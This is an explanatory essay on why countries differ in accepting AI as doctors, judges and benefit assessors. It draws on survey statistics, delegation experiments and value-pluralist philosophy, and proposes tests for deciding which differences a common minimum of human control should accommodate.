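The model also predicted too little fear of AI judges, so people must have some objection to them that the eight traits do not cover. Many participants in the Global Dialogues thought humans should decide because humans are the ones affected, and this may be the missing objection. In China, Japan and Turkey, where fear was lowest, a higher count was not associated with less fear. Dong and colleagues declined to speculate about this, since a few exceptions are likely in any set of 20 countries.

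How fair AI could become is mostly a question of fact, while how tolerant a judge should be is closer to a question of value. Countries differed more on the factual questions, with a variance between them of 31.5 to 120.5 for the ratings of AI's potential and 14.8 to 65.1 for the requirements. But countries that expected more of AI were no less afraid of it. On their own, ratings of AI's potential explained less than 0.1% of the variance in average fear, while requirements explained 28.5%. The comparison favours requirements, because participants rated them separately for each occupation but rated AI's potential only once. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a public information campaign about AI would reduce the differences in fear between countries.

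### The human alternative, and experience with AI

People who accept an AI decision-maker may simply have a low opinion of the human one. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies that suggest this. Participants in Singapore became more favourable to algorithms in health care when researchers drew their attention to unequal access. In a field experiment in China, workers considered it fairer for an algorithm than a human to assign their tasks. People don't need unusual values to respond in these ways. Someone in any country who expects an official to favour relatives has a reason to prefer a program.

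A survey could easily check this for the benefit claim by asking people to rate how fairly and quickly their benefit office handles claims, then comparing people in different countries who gave the same rating. If the gap in acceptance mostly disappears, the countries differ in their benefit offices more than in their values.

Experience with AI is harder to interpret because it can make people's attitudes to AI either more positive or more negative. Yam and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese students who had seen real robots had less negative attitudes to them, but also point out that people who live with machines learn how the machines fail. Knowledge may matter as much as experience. In *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, participants with more statistical knowledge trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, and more when the stakes were low and the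 algorithm was familiar. So two countries could differ over AI judges but agree about film recommendations because one teaches more statistics.

A country's reputation for robots is a poor guide to how much experience its people have with them. Yam and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Haring and colleagues in which Japanese participants had seen more robots in the media than European participants had, but had encountered fewer in person.

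### How much of the disagreement lies between countries

Talking about "the French view" of AI implies that French people mostly agree with each other. The 35-country survey contains enough figures to test this kind of claim. Yankouskaya and colleagues modelled the chance that a person says yes to a role, given the role, the person's gender, and traits such as trust and optimism. The variation that these predictors leave unexplained has three parts: differences between countries, differences in overall willingness across roles between people in the same country, and variation particular to a single answer.

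The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. On that scale, statisticians by convention give the last part a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Yankouskaya and colleagues report a variance between countries, C, of 0.541. They also report an adjusted intraclass correlation of 0.52, which is the share of the unexplained variation that lies between countries and between people taken together. If R is the variance between people in the same country, then

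(C + R) / (C + R + 3.29) = 0.52.

This makes C + R about 3.56, so R is about 3.02 and the total is about 6.85.

| Unexplained variation | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between countries | 0.54 | 8% |
| Between people in the same country, across all four roles | 3.02 | 44% |
| Particular to a single answer | 3.29 | 48% |

Yankouskaya and colleagues do not give these shares, but they follow from the published figures. Suppose one country is a standard deviation more willing than average and another is a standard deviation less willing, and we pick one person at random from each, with the same gender and the same traits. If willingness follows a normal distribution, the shares imply that the person from the more willing country will be the more willing of the two about 73% of the time.

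The results of the fear survey are similar. The variance of an average of 500 answers is one five-hundredth of the variance of the individual answers. The variances of 1.0 to 4.2 between synthetic countries therefore imply variances of very roughly 500 to 2,100 between individuals. The variance between the real countries is at most 37.1.

A share of 8% can still matter for the law, because a small shift in the average can turn a minority into a majority. But a negotiator who says "our culture rejects AI doctors" is describing an average of people who disagree a great deal. The 8% also includes the effects of governments, health services, translation and sampling, so it is not a measure of culture. A country may contain several cultures, and the differences between them fall within the 44%. The 44% also includes a general habit of agreeing with survey questions, so not all of it is disagreement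 about AI.

Gender and the individual traits account for about 28% of the variance between countries, which was 0.75 before Yankouskaya and colleagues added them as predictors. One of the traits, trust in online information, is at least partly a belief about how reliable that information is.

Asking people what their compatriots think is not a reliable way to find out a country's views. Dong and colleagues asked participants to estimate how afraid most people in their country were. Participants relied heavily on their own fear and adjusted it slightly upwards, so most overestimated the national average. In South Korea and the United Kingdom, offering half the participants a reward for accuracy made no significant difference.

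### Government, norms and religion

One of several theories about why countries disagree concerns their political systems. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared national averages from a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with an index of democracy that runs from 0 to 10. Acceptance of AI was lower in more democratic countries, by 0.13 points on the survey's scale for each extra point on the index. The difference shrank to 0.05 points after controlling for age, gender, education, national income and AI literacy. Stated trust in AI was also lower in more democratic countries, but after the same controls this association was too weak to distinguish from chance.

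The result for acceptance holds up fairly well. Kiss and Rosa-García found a similar pattern with two other indices of democracy, and with scores from 2017, before the AI boom. The pattern also held when they excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they accounted for how individualistic each country is. However, their paper has not been peer reviewed, and the fullest model uses 11 predictors for only 47 countries.

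AI literacy seems to explain more of the variation in acceptance than democracy does. Kiss and Rosa-García measured literacy by people's knowledge of AI, their confidence in using it and whether they had received training. Adding only these three measures cut the association between democracy and acceptance from 0.13 to 0.03 and raised the share of variance explained from 49% to 88%. It is unclear whether literacy or acceptance comes first, since people who already like AI are more likely to learn about it.

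Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live under opaque governments get used to opaque decisions, or come to defend the institutions they have, but they did not test either idea. People under authoritarian governments may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes, even in an anonymous survey, in which case part of the measured gap would not reflect a real difference in opinion.

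Another theory concerns how strictly a society enforces its norms. Psychologists call strict societies tight and permissive ones loose. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest, but could not test, that people in tight societies may find it more legitimate for AI to decide by formal rules. They note that researchers often describe Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China as tight. *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026) offers more direct evidence from 172 managers in seven countries, who responded to hypothetical business decisions. Managers in tighter cultures relied more on AI advice, and their reliance increased further when a government endorsed AI.

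But tightness is a property of the country, so the study in effect compares seven cases, with about 25 managers in each. The managers were also receiving advice, which is level 1, and their reliance on it is weak evidence of whether they would let a program refuse a benefit claim. Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between cultural looseness and fear of AI in any of the six occupations. They also found none for religiosity, national income, the rule of law, individualism or any other national index they tried. With only 20 countries, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

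Yam and colleagues offer an explanation from religion and history. Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow that objects may have spirits, while Christian traditions set humans apart from everything else. On this view, people in East Asia can more easily see machines as part of the natural world, whereas people in the West tend to see them as outsiders and rivals. Popular culture reinforces the difference, since Japanese children grow up with Astro Boy, a friendly robot hero, and Americans grow up with the Terminator.

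Japan's low level of fear in the 20-country survey fits this account, but Turkey's low fear and Egypt's high willingness do not, since neither country has a Shinto or Buddhist tradition. The account also concerns robots, which people can imagine as companions, and may not apply to a program that calculates a benefit. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of their proposed mechanisms are untested. They also describe studies that found little difference to explain. In 2009, MacDorman and colleagues found that Japanese and American participants both preferred humans to robots and associated robots with weapons, the Americans only slightly more. Haring and colleagues found similar attitudes and levels of fear among Japanese and European participants.

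None of these theories has strong enough evidence for a regulator to rely on. The evidence on government is the strongest, because it covers the most countries and has survived the most checks.

### When the choice has consequences

Most of this evidence is about what people say, and they may act differently when a decision is theirs to make. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested this in two experiments with about 5,640 participants. The choice was between donating $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could choose for themselves or hand the choice over without learning the result, either to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. The donations were real for everyone in the first experiment and for some people in the second. When they were real,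 the researchers paid them out for one participant in ten.

People delegated the choice more often to an AI than to a human. In the first experiment, mostly with students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the human, counting real and hypothetical choices together. This gap did not differ significantly between the two countries, but comparing two rich Western countries is a weak test of the effect of culture.

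These results are consistent with the preference for humans that Kaiser and colleagues found in a forced choice. Here people could keep the decision, and at least 70% did. The human delegate was also a stranger with no special expertise, unlike a doctor or judge. The experiments show that some people who want to be rid of a hard moral choice find it easier to give to a machine than to a person. In the second experiment, 41.0% of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy.

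In the second experiment, Hüholt and Szech compared the real donation with a hypothetical one. With an AI available, 25.9% of people said they would delegate the hypothetical choice, and 29.7% delegated the real one. With a human available, the figures were 20.7% for the hypothetical choice and 15.9% for the real one. The preference for AI was therefore about 5 points for the hypothetical donation and about 14 points for the real one, so a survey with only hypothetical questions would have missed most of it.

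The experiment also complicates the check on factual beliefs. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people persuade themselves to believe in the AI so that they can give it the responsibility. The effect is small, but it means that people sometimes believe an AI is capable because they want to delegate to it. A survey that finds both the belief and the wish to delegate therefore cannot show which came first.

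The participants were deciding about other people's children, so they were in the position of the caseworker rather than the claimant. A caseworker who dreads refusing a sick woman may be glad to let a program do it, while the woman wants a human to hear her. If most people surveyed in one country imagine themselves as the caseworker, and most in another imagine themselves as the claimant, the gap between the results will look like a difference in values.

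A better survey for the benefit claim would give people in both countries the same scenario and put them in the claimant's position. It would state how often the program and the caseworker make mistakes, how long each takes, and who can change a refusal. It would then ask respondents which of the four levels of delegation they would accept. Some will not believe the stated error rates, so the survey should also ask whether they do. If people who believe the same things about the program and the benefit office still answer differently in the two countries, and give different reasons, a difference in values becomes the most likely explanation.

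## Judging which differences deserve room

Suppose two countries run such a survey about sentences for burglary. People in both countries agree on how reliable the program is and how honest their judges are. Yet most people in one would let the program set sentences, with a judge available on request (level 3), while most people in the other want a judge to set every sentence (level 1). Whoever drafts a common limit has to decide whether to permit both arrangements. The disagreement alone doesn't settle this, because one of the countries might be wrong.

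### The values in conflict

A 24-year-old man has pleaded guilty to breaking into a closed shop. He has one earlier conviction, he has paid for the damage, and he looks after his sick mother. Judges in his city give between six months and three years for cases that look alike on paper. The program would give 18 months to anyone with his offence and record.

The usual argument for a judge is that dignity requires a court to treat the man as a person with something to say, not just sort him into a category. But a judge who decides the case in four minutes without looking up doesn't treat him with much dignity either.

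A judge can also answer for a sentence by giving reasons in public and defending them on appeal. Nobody can usefully blame a program. But the law could make a court president answer for everything the program decides, so accountability is a better argument for naming a responsible person than for having a judge set each sentence.

Mercy is harder to replace. A judge can shorten a sentence for a reason that isn't in the rules. A parliament could tell the program to consider whether a defendant has sick parents, but the next defendant will have a reason nobody foresaw. The same discretion also lets a judge be lenient with a man who reminds him of his son and harsh with one who doesn't.

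People may also want their own officials to judge them, even if a program would do it better. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin observed that people who fought for freedom usually wanted to be governed by themselves or their representatives, even if sternly. A parliament could enact the program's rules, so self-government does not require a human at every hearing. But citizens must be able to understand and change those rules, which is easier with a published table of points than with a model trained on old cases.

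Finally, who sentences the man may affect his relation to the community that punishes him. The philosopher Antony Duff argued in his 2001 book *Punishment, Communication, and Community* that punishment should communicate censure to the offender and give him a way to respond. If Duff is right, an 18-month sentence from a program is a different punishment from the same sentence given by a judge.

There is also a moral case for the program. In 1973 an American judge, Marvin Frankel, complained in *Criminal Sentences* that a defendant's punishment depended on which judge he got. Congress later set up a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which bound federal judges until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Consistency protects the burglar who would have got three years from a harsher judge. Access matters too. Where judges are scarce, a defendant can wait in jail for longer than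 any sentence he would receive, and where judges take bribes, a poor man who asks for mercy is unlikely to get it.

Accuracy and impartiality help the program's case less than they seem to. A researcher can check how well a program predicts reoffending, but nobody can observe the correct sentence, so a program can be accurate about only part of the question. And a program that learned from biased judges will apply their bias consistently. Sabelo Mhlambi, who works on technology and human rights, gave this explanation for why sentencing programs have wrongly rated African Americans as more likely than white people to reoffend, in BU Today's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*

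No arrangement fully secures all of these values. If judges can depart from the program's 18 months, mercy becomes possible, but some of the old variation in sentences returns. If they can only reduce the sentence, nobody gets three years, but defendants with good lawyers will get most of the reductions. Under Level 3, only defendants who ask for a judge get one, and the man may not know he can ask.

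### Why there may be no single correct order

Berlin saw no guarantee that all genuine values fit together in a final harmony. He thought ordinary experience suggests that they do not, since people keep having to choose between ends that matter equally. He wrote that grading all values on one scale would represent "moral decision as an operation which a slide rule could, in principle, perform". He was attacking moral theories, so his remark does not show that a program must never set a criminal sentence. But if he was right, no engineer can discover the correct trade-off between mercy and consistency, and somebody has to choose one.

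Berlin's appeal to experience is not a proof. A utilitarian, who ranks every option by the well-being it produces, can agree that choices feel tragic and still think that one option produces more well-being. Berlin also left it unclear what it means for values to lack a common measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers call two things incommensurable if people can rank them but cannot say how much better one is. Others, including Joseph Raz, reserve the word for things that people cannot rank at all.

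In his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz counted two options as incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. This sounds impossible, but a small improvement can reveal it. Let J be sentencing by judges and P sentencing by the program, and suppose that after careful thought neither seems better. Let P+ be the program with a slight improvement, such as sentences that arrive a day sooner. Writing > for "better than" and = for "equally good",

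if J = P and P+ > P, then P+ > J.

But most people torn between J and P would not think one day settles the matter. If they are right, J and P were not equally good to begin with.

Raz concluded that reason does not rank such options. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks they could instead be on a par, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. One of her arguments, applied to sentencing, starts with judges who sell every verdict and are clearly worse than the program. The judges then improve in small steps until they are as good as those in J. A small step should not make comparable options incomparable, so J and P must be comparable too. Critics reply that many small steps can add up to a large change, and that it may be indeterminate which option is better. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* treats parity, incomparability and indeterminacy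 as separate phenomena.

If J and P are on a par, a large enough change in either makes one better than the other. A program that halved the number of people who serve needlessly long sentences might be better than honest judges, and honest judges are clearly better than a program that punishes people for their postcode. Parity therefore makes several arrangements defensible, but not all of them. A country that once made a defensible choice may have to reconsider it as programs improve or courts get worse.

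The first of the two neighbours puts consistency first because it lived under a dictatorship whose judges punished whomever they liked. The second once had rigid mandatory sentences that filled its prisons with minor offenders, so it gives priority to mercy. Each gives up some of the value the other prefers and can explain why. In later work, Chang argued that people who face options on a par can give themselves a reason to prefer one by committing to it. A country could make a similar commitment through its constitution.

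### The argument for leaving room

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* separates the claim that there are many values from the observation that people in the world use many value systems. Berlin's pluralism is the first. A drafter has to deal with the second, and needs an argument to get from there to a rule:

1. Societies rank the values at stake differently.
2. Some of these differences are not errors of fact.
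3. Reason does not single out one ranking as correct.
4. Imposing a ranking on people who reasonably reject it wrongs them.
5. Common limits should therefore leave room for different rankings.

Premise 1 is true of laws and institutions, which put one value ahead of another. It is misleading about populations, because most of the disagreement recorded in surveys is between people in the same country. When a government says how its society ranks consistency and mercy, it is usually describing the view of the group that prevailed in that disagreement.

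Premise 2 is easy to support because it claims only that *some* differences are not errors of fact. For example, most participants in the Global Dialogues rejected AI sentencing even when asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately. It is much harder to show that a particular difference between two countries is not an error of fact.

Premise 3 is the most disputed. A utilitarian rejects it, and so does someone who thinks that only a being capable of guilt may ever punish another. Berlin, Raz and Chang give reasons to believe it, but a drafter can rely on the weaker claim that careful people disagree in good faith. John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) lists ordinary reasons why they do: the evidence is complex, the concepts are vague, and people's experiences shape how they weigh things. A person can accept all of this and still believe that one ranking is correct. Premise 4 concerns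 people who *reasonably* reject a ranking, which they can do even if that ranking is correct.

The argument's moral force comes mostly from premise 4, which does not follow from the other premises. A state wrongs nobody by choosing which side of the road people drive on, even though reason does not single out either side. Sentencing is different because people have deep convictions about punishment, and two countries can sentence burglars differently without creating the danger that mixed driving rules would. So the premise is plausible where the matter is serious and uniformity is not urgent. It also applies within a country. The burglar who wants a judge may reasonably reject his own government's ranking, and a government that relies on premise 4 against an international body cannot ignore it when he does.

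The conclusion needs a fifth premise, that leaving room does not lead to a greater wrong. If a country uses its freedom to jail people on a program's guess, the wrong to them may outweigh the wrong of interfering. The argument also leaves open how much room to leave. It is compatible with a common minimum, because a limit that excludes only what no reasonable ranking supports does not impose a ranking on anyone who reasonably rejects it.

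The table compares three positions. A universalist here is someone who thinks that one ranking is correct for everyone.

| Step | Relativist | Universalist | Pluralist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Societies rank differently | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2. Some differences are not errors of fact | Accepts | Accepts, but adds that people can be wrong about values too | Accepts |
| 3. Reason singles out no ranking | Accepts for all rankings | Rejects, but can accept that reasonable people disagree | Accepts within a range, and calls some rankings mistaken |
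| 4. Imposing a ranking wrongs people | Can accept only as true for some cultures | Can accept as a duty everyone has | Can accept as one consideration among several |
| 5. Limits should leave room | Cannot require it of everyone | Accepts if step 4 holds and uniformity is not worth more | Accepts, above a minimum |

### Whether relativism or pluralism supports tolerance

Relativism is a poor defence of cultural freedom, though people often appeal to it for that purpose. Bernard Williams explained why in *Morality* (1972). Some relativists say that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and conclude that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another. But that conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to every society, which their premise rules out. If the members of an international body come from cultures that approve of interference, a consistent relativist has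 to say that interfering is right for them.

A defender of accommodation can avoid the problem by presenting premise 4 openly as a universal duty, but then people can ask for reasons to believe in the duty, and governments that invoke it owe the same respect to their own citizens. Williams himself later allowed a limited relativism about societies so remote that nobody could now adopt their way of life, such as Bronze Age chiefdoms. This exception does not help here, since countries that buy the same software and sit on the same standards committees could adopt each other's ways of life.

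It is less clear whether pluralism supports liberal institutions. Berlin thought it favors a measure of individual freedom, because people who must choose between ultimate ends have reason to value the freedom to choose. John Gray, in his books *Isaiah Berlin* and *Two Faces of Liberalism*, replied that if no value has general priority, neither does freedom of choice. In his view, a regime that puts harmony or piety first may be as legitimate as a liberal one, and the best people can hope for is peaceful coexistence on negotiated terms.

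In 1994, George Crowder argued that pluralism gives no particular support to liberalism, but he later changed his mind. In his 2002 book *Liberalism and Value Pluralism*, he argued that people who take many values seriously have reason to want a society with room for many of them, and that citizens need personal autonomy to choose well among conflicting goods. In *Liberal Pluralism*, published the same year, William Galston also defended liberal institutions but was warier of promoting autonomy. He argued that a state should let groups live by their own rankings of values, even illiberal ones, provided that members have a real chance to leave.

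Gray seems right that "freedom comes first" does not follow from "no value always comes first" alone. Crowder and Galston both need further premises about what people are owed. But even Gray accepted that some evils make any kind of worthwhile life impossible, and that no regime may inflict them. Berlin also insisted that there are frontiers no authority may cross, and gave as examples of crossing them convicting a man without trial and punishing him under a retroactive law. All four philosophers therefore leave room for a common minimum, but their examples do not settle whether a program may set a sentence after a fair trial.

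Under Galston's condition, a religious community can let a program settle disputes among members who are free to leave. But a prisoner cannot leave, and a disability claimant has no other benefits office to apply to. Where the state decides and people cannot leave, the freedom to exit justifies very little, so anyone drafting limits on AI has to rely on something like Crowder's concern for whether individuals can object.

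Berlin's account of the frontiers also has a weakness. He based them on rules that people have accepted so widely and for so long that following them has become part of being a normal human being. But people also accepted slavery widely and for a long time. The test also offers little guidance on software, which has no long-settled rules. Anyone drafting a minimum standard for AI will need to give reasons for it as well as show consensus.

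### Preferences formed under bad conditions, and who speaks for a culture

People sometimes accept what they have because they cannot imagine getting anything better. Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were generally more deprived. Berlin made the same point about politics when he wrote that under a successful despotism "the slaves may proclaim their freedom quite sincerely" while remaining slaves.

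If claimants who have never met a helpful official say they are content to have a program decide their cases, that is weak evidence that they value consistency above being heard. But an outsider can use this objection to dismiss any preference he dislikes. Someone who prefers a program because the local judge takes bribes has adapted to bad conditions and is still thinking clearly. It helps to ask whether people would still choose the program if an honest judge were available. If they wouldn't, their preference didn't reflect a ranking of values, and their country needs better courts more than it needs outsiders to defer to that preference. The program may still be the best option they have until the courts improve.

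The same caution applies to leaders who speak for a whole people. In the early 1990s Lee Kuan Yew, who had governed Singapore for three decades, argued that East Asian societies put order and family ahead of individual liberty, and that Western governments should not press their own system on them. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean opposition leader whom a military court had sentenced to death in 1980 and who became president in 1998, was among those who answered him. In his 1994 essay *Is Culture Destiny?*, he argued that Asian traditions have their own democratic roots. For example, the Confucian philosopher Mencius taught that a people may remove a tyrant.

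Sen made the broader case in his 1997 lecture *Human Rights and Asian Values*. Asia holds about 60% of the world's population and has no single set of values. Its history, like Europe's, includes both advocates of strict discipline and rulers who defended tolerance, such as the Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar. Confucius himself advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offends him. Sen also pointed out that the people who speak to foreigners about Asian values tend to be officials, and that the dissidents they silence are equally Asian.

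Tolerant emperors do not prove that tolerance was ever common, and a defender of Lee could reply that most people in a given country prefer order. This reply does not refute Sen's argument, because he needed only to show that the traditions contain real disagreement. Showing what most people in one country prefer today requires evidence, and a minister's statement is poor evidence. When a minister says that "our culture accepts" automated sentencing, a drafter should ask whose views the minister is relying on and whether any of those people have ever appeared before a court.

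### Relational accounts, and the arguments within them

Ubuntu is a Nguni word for humanness, and philosophers use it for southern African ideas about how people become fully human through their relations with others. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, Mhlambi applies it to AI, arguing that Western thinkers made rationality the mark of a person and used this standard to exclude women and colonised peoples, and that AI developers have inherited it. In his words, "It's through our harmonious relationships with others that we become people." The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) summarises his conclusion that the harms of automated decision-making are fundamentally violations of this relational personhood.

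A correct prediction about the burglar is not enough. A program that scores him alone leaves out the mother who depends on him, and it was trained on the records of an unequal society. *Beyond the Algorithm* makes a similar point about medicine, describing a system that identifies a patient's risk and recommends the best-supported treatment without accounting for the patient's family obligations, religious commitments or ability to follow the treatment. A doctor at level 1 could take these into account.

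But Mhlambi does not simply prefer human judges, who were the source of the bias in his own sentencing example. He told BU Today that communities should take part in building AI systems, more people should have the skills to build them, and companies should put people before profit. None of these remedies limits how much people can delegate to AI. In an interview quoted by Berkman Klein Center (2020), he accepted that building AI this way will often be slow. The delay harms defendants waiting in jail if a fair program would have helped them.

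Relational thinking also changes what counts as human control. Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) argue in *Decolonizing AI Ethics* that AI ethics has relied on a narrow idea of autonomy as rational self-determination, and so misses many of the ways people lose it. A right of appeal designed for a confident individual may do little for someone who has always dealt with officials through relatives. On a relational view, a family member or community group should perhaps be able to appeal on that person's behalf.

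Philosophers who draw on Ubuntu disagree about questions a sentencing rule has to settle, such as what an offender loses by doing wrong. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, reports Mhlambi's view that people can lose personhood by harming their community and can regain it. This supports sentences that give an offender a chance to regain personhood, but it might also seem to permit treating him as less than a person until he does. Other philosophers reply that a wrongdoer falls short of moral excellence but keeps his full worth as a human being.

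People who draw on Ubuntu disagree about impersonal rules. Thaddeus Metz, who defends Ubuntu as a modern ethical theory, argues that it can require officials to keep their distance and follow impartial rules. In *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, Metz (2014) concedes that something is missing between clerk and client when a state office treats clients as numbers. But if benefits depended on how well clients got on with individual clerks, the state as a whole would be treating its residents badly. The state also needs standard procedures to serve large numbers of people. Metz was writing about human officials, but much of his reasoning would support using a program for routine claims, even though people often cite Ubuntu against such programs.

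Metz was answering Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi, who had argued in 2013 that Ubuntu is obsolete. They held that it needs small, close communities, and that political elites invoke a return to authentic African life to shut out other ways of being African. Metz largely accepted the political complaint but denied that misuse of an idea makes it false. He added that compassion and hospitality to strangers are possible in Johannesburg. Matolino continued the dispute in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu* (2015), and Adeate extended the sceptical side in *The end of ubuntu* (2022).

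African governments also differ in how they treat Ubuntu. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and found that only Benin's reflects Ubuntu, and only indirectly. He argues that the idea is too general to guide developers and is not shared across the continent, and cites as further evidence that South Africa's drafters left it out of the final constitution. However, IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Uses of Ubuntu under the South African Constitution* reports that some critics see the omission as part of a continuing destruction of African ways of knowing. An official text may omit a value because few people hold it or because those who hold it had little power over the drafting, and the omission alone does not show which.

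South Africa's Constitutional Court drew on Ubuntu when it abolished the death penalty in 1995. Nortje (2024), in *Decolonising the South African Criminal Procedure*, argues that judges should also use Ubuntu in ordinary sentencing, which they have been reluctant to do. A program trained on their past sentencing decisions would make it harder for them to do so, since it would learn mostly from cases in which Ubuntu played no part.

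Confucian ethics also begins from relationships, but it puts more emphasis on roles and on the shared practices, or rituals, through which people learn to fill them. Pak-Hang Wong's 2012 paper *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* proposed a Confucian ethics of technology as an alternative to frameworks drawn from Western philosophy. In *Rituals and Machines* (2019), he considered whether people will lose moral skill as they deal less with each other and more with machines. In the same way, judges who rarely set a sentence could gradually forget how. That would weaken level 3 in particular, because the burglar's protection depends on a reviewer who still has good judgement.

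Chinese thinkers were arguing about discretion and consistency two thousand years before computers, and their tradition gives a drafter no single answer on whether a human should decide. Many Confucians want a human to decide, and they can cite Xunzi, who wrote in the third century BC that there are people who produce order but no laws that produce it by themselves. In 1663 another Confucian, Huang Zongxi, reversed the saying, arguing that a state needs good laws before good people can govern well. Han Fei, by tradition a student of Xunzi but an opponent of the Confucians, went further. He held that an average ruler who keeps to fixed laws will do better than a brilliant one who follows his own mind, just as a clumsy carpenter does well with a compass and square.

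### A test for drafters

Four questions help to sort the differences that remain.

1. *Would the two sides still disagree if they believed the same facts?* If not, they need information, such as error rates for each group of defendants, waiting times and evidence of bribery. A limit based on disputed facts should have an expiry date.
2. *Does each ranking give some weight to what the other protects?* A ranking that gives it none falls outside the reasonable range and earns no deference.
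3. *Would the people who live with the decisions say the same if they could speak safely and had a real alternative?* If not, or if nobody has asked them, the government's account of its culture should not count for much, and dissenters need protection.
4. *Can a person who disagrees avoid the arrangement or contest the result?* If not, even a sincere majority should get its way only on the general rule, and the individual should keep a way to object.

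A difference deserves deference if it passes all four questions. The questions can also lead to more than one response at once, as some of these cases show.

| Case | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Two countries with honest courts choose levels 1 and 3 for burglary | Defer to both, but make the judge at level 3 easy to reach |
| People accept a sentencing program because local judges take bribes | Permit it for a fixed period, publish evidence on the courts and repair them |
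| Patients reject a stroke program because they wrongly believe that doctors miss fewer strokes | Give them the figures |
| A patient knows the figures and still wants a doctor's diagnosis | Respect the choice for that patient, without denying the program to others |
| A minister says that the national culture accepts automatic benefit refusals, and claimants are afraid to complain | Protect complainants and ask claimants independently before deferring |

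In the first case, a minority in the level 3 country still want a judge from the start. Letting each defendant ask for one before sentencing would add little burden if few did. If nearly all of them asked, the people who accepted the program in the survey were probably not imagining themselves as defendants.

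## Drafting a minimum of human control that different value systems can accept

A common minimum has to bind people who disagree about why anyone deserves protection. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, had to satisfy Catholics, communists, Confucians and liberals. One draft of its first article said that human beings are endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience, and Brazil wanted the article to mention God. Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, objected that many of his compatriots had other traditions. The delegates left God out and deleted "by nature", so the article says that people have reason and conscience but not where these come from.

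The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who had promoted a UNESCO survey of thinkers' views on human rights in 1947–48, gave the best-known description of this kind of agreement. In the version V. Bradley Lewis quotes, he said that people can agree on which rights to protect "provided no one asks us why". Maritain still thought the reasons mattered. Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, cites a passage in which Maritain calls his own justification the only one with a firm foundation in truth. Maritain adds that he can still agree on practical matters with people who are just as certain of theirs.

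Maritain was more a commentator on the Declaration than one of its drafters. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, calls his role in the drafting marginal, and the historian Samuel Moyn says much the same in Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights*. The Declaration passed by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions, a narrower agreement than the UNESCO Courier suggests when it describes the Declaration as adopted "by humanity as a whole". Saudi Arabia abstained partly because of the right to change one's religion, and South Africa, which was building apartheid, also abstained. The UN had fewer than sixty members, as First Things' *Human Dignity, Human Rights* points out, and colonial powers still ruled much of Africa and Asia.

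### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

John Rawls gave the most developed account of how such an agreement could last. In his account, the drafter accepts that free people will keep holding different reasonable doctrines. The drafter proposes a rule for a limited subject, such as how officials treat claimants, and argues for it using only ideas that citizens already share as citizens. Followers of each doctrine then check whether their own beliefs also give them reasons to support the rule. If they do, the result is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rule for reasons from their own outlooks. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to break it.

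The method tends to fail at the start, when the drafter chooses which ideas to treat as shared. Rawls was looking for a conception of justice for "free and equal citizens", a phrase that *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes from *Political Liberalism*. People who do not see themselves or their neighbours as free and equal may find that the drafter has classed them as unreasonable before the discussion begins.

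Taylor applied the idea to relations between civilisations by separating norms of conduct from their justifications. He also separated a norm from its legal form. "I have a right to life" means more than "it is wrong to kill me", because the holder of a right can waive it and help to enforce it, so a society can accept the norm while distrusting the legal form. Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) reports Taylor's example of Buddhist reverence for life, which supports much the same protections as Western humanism for very different reasons. It also reports Donald Emmerson's objection that authoritarian states leave little space for a consensus to form freely. In such states, a government can present its own signature as its people's agreement.

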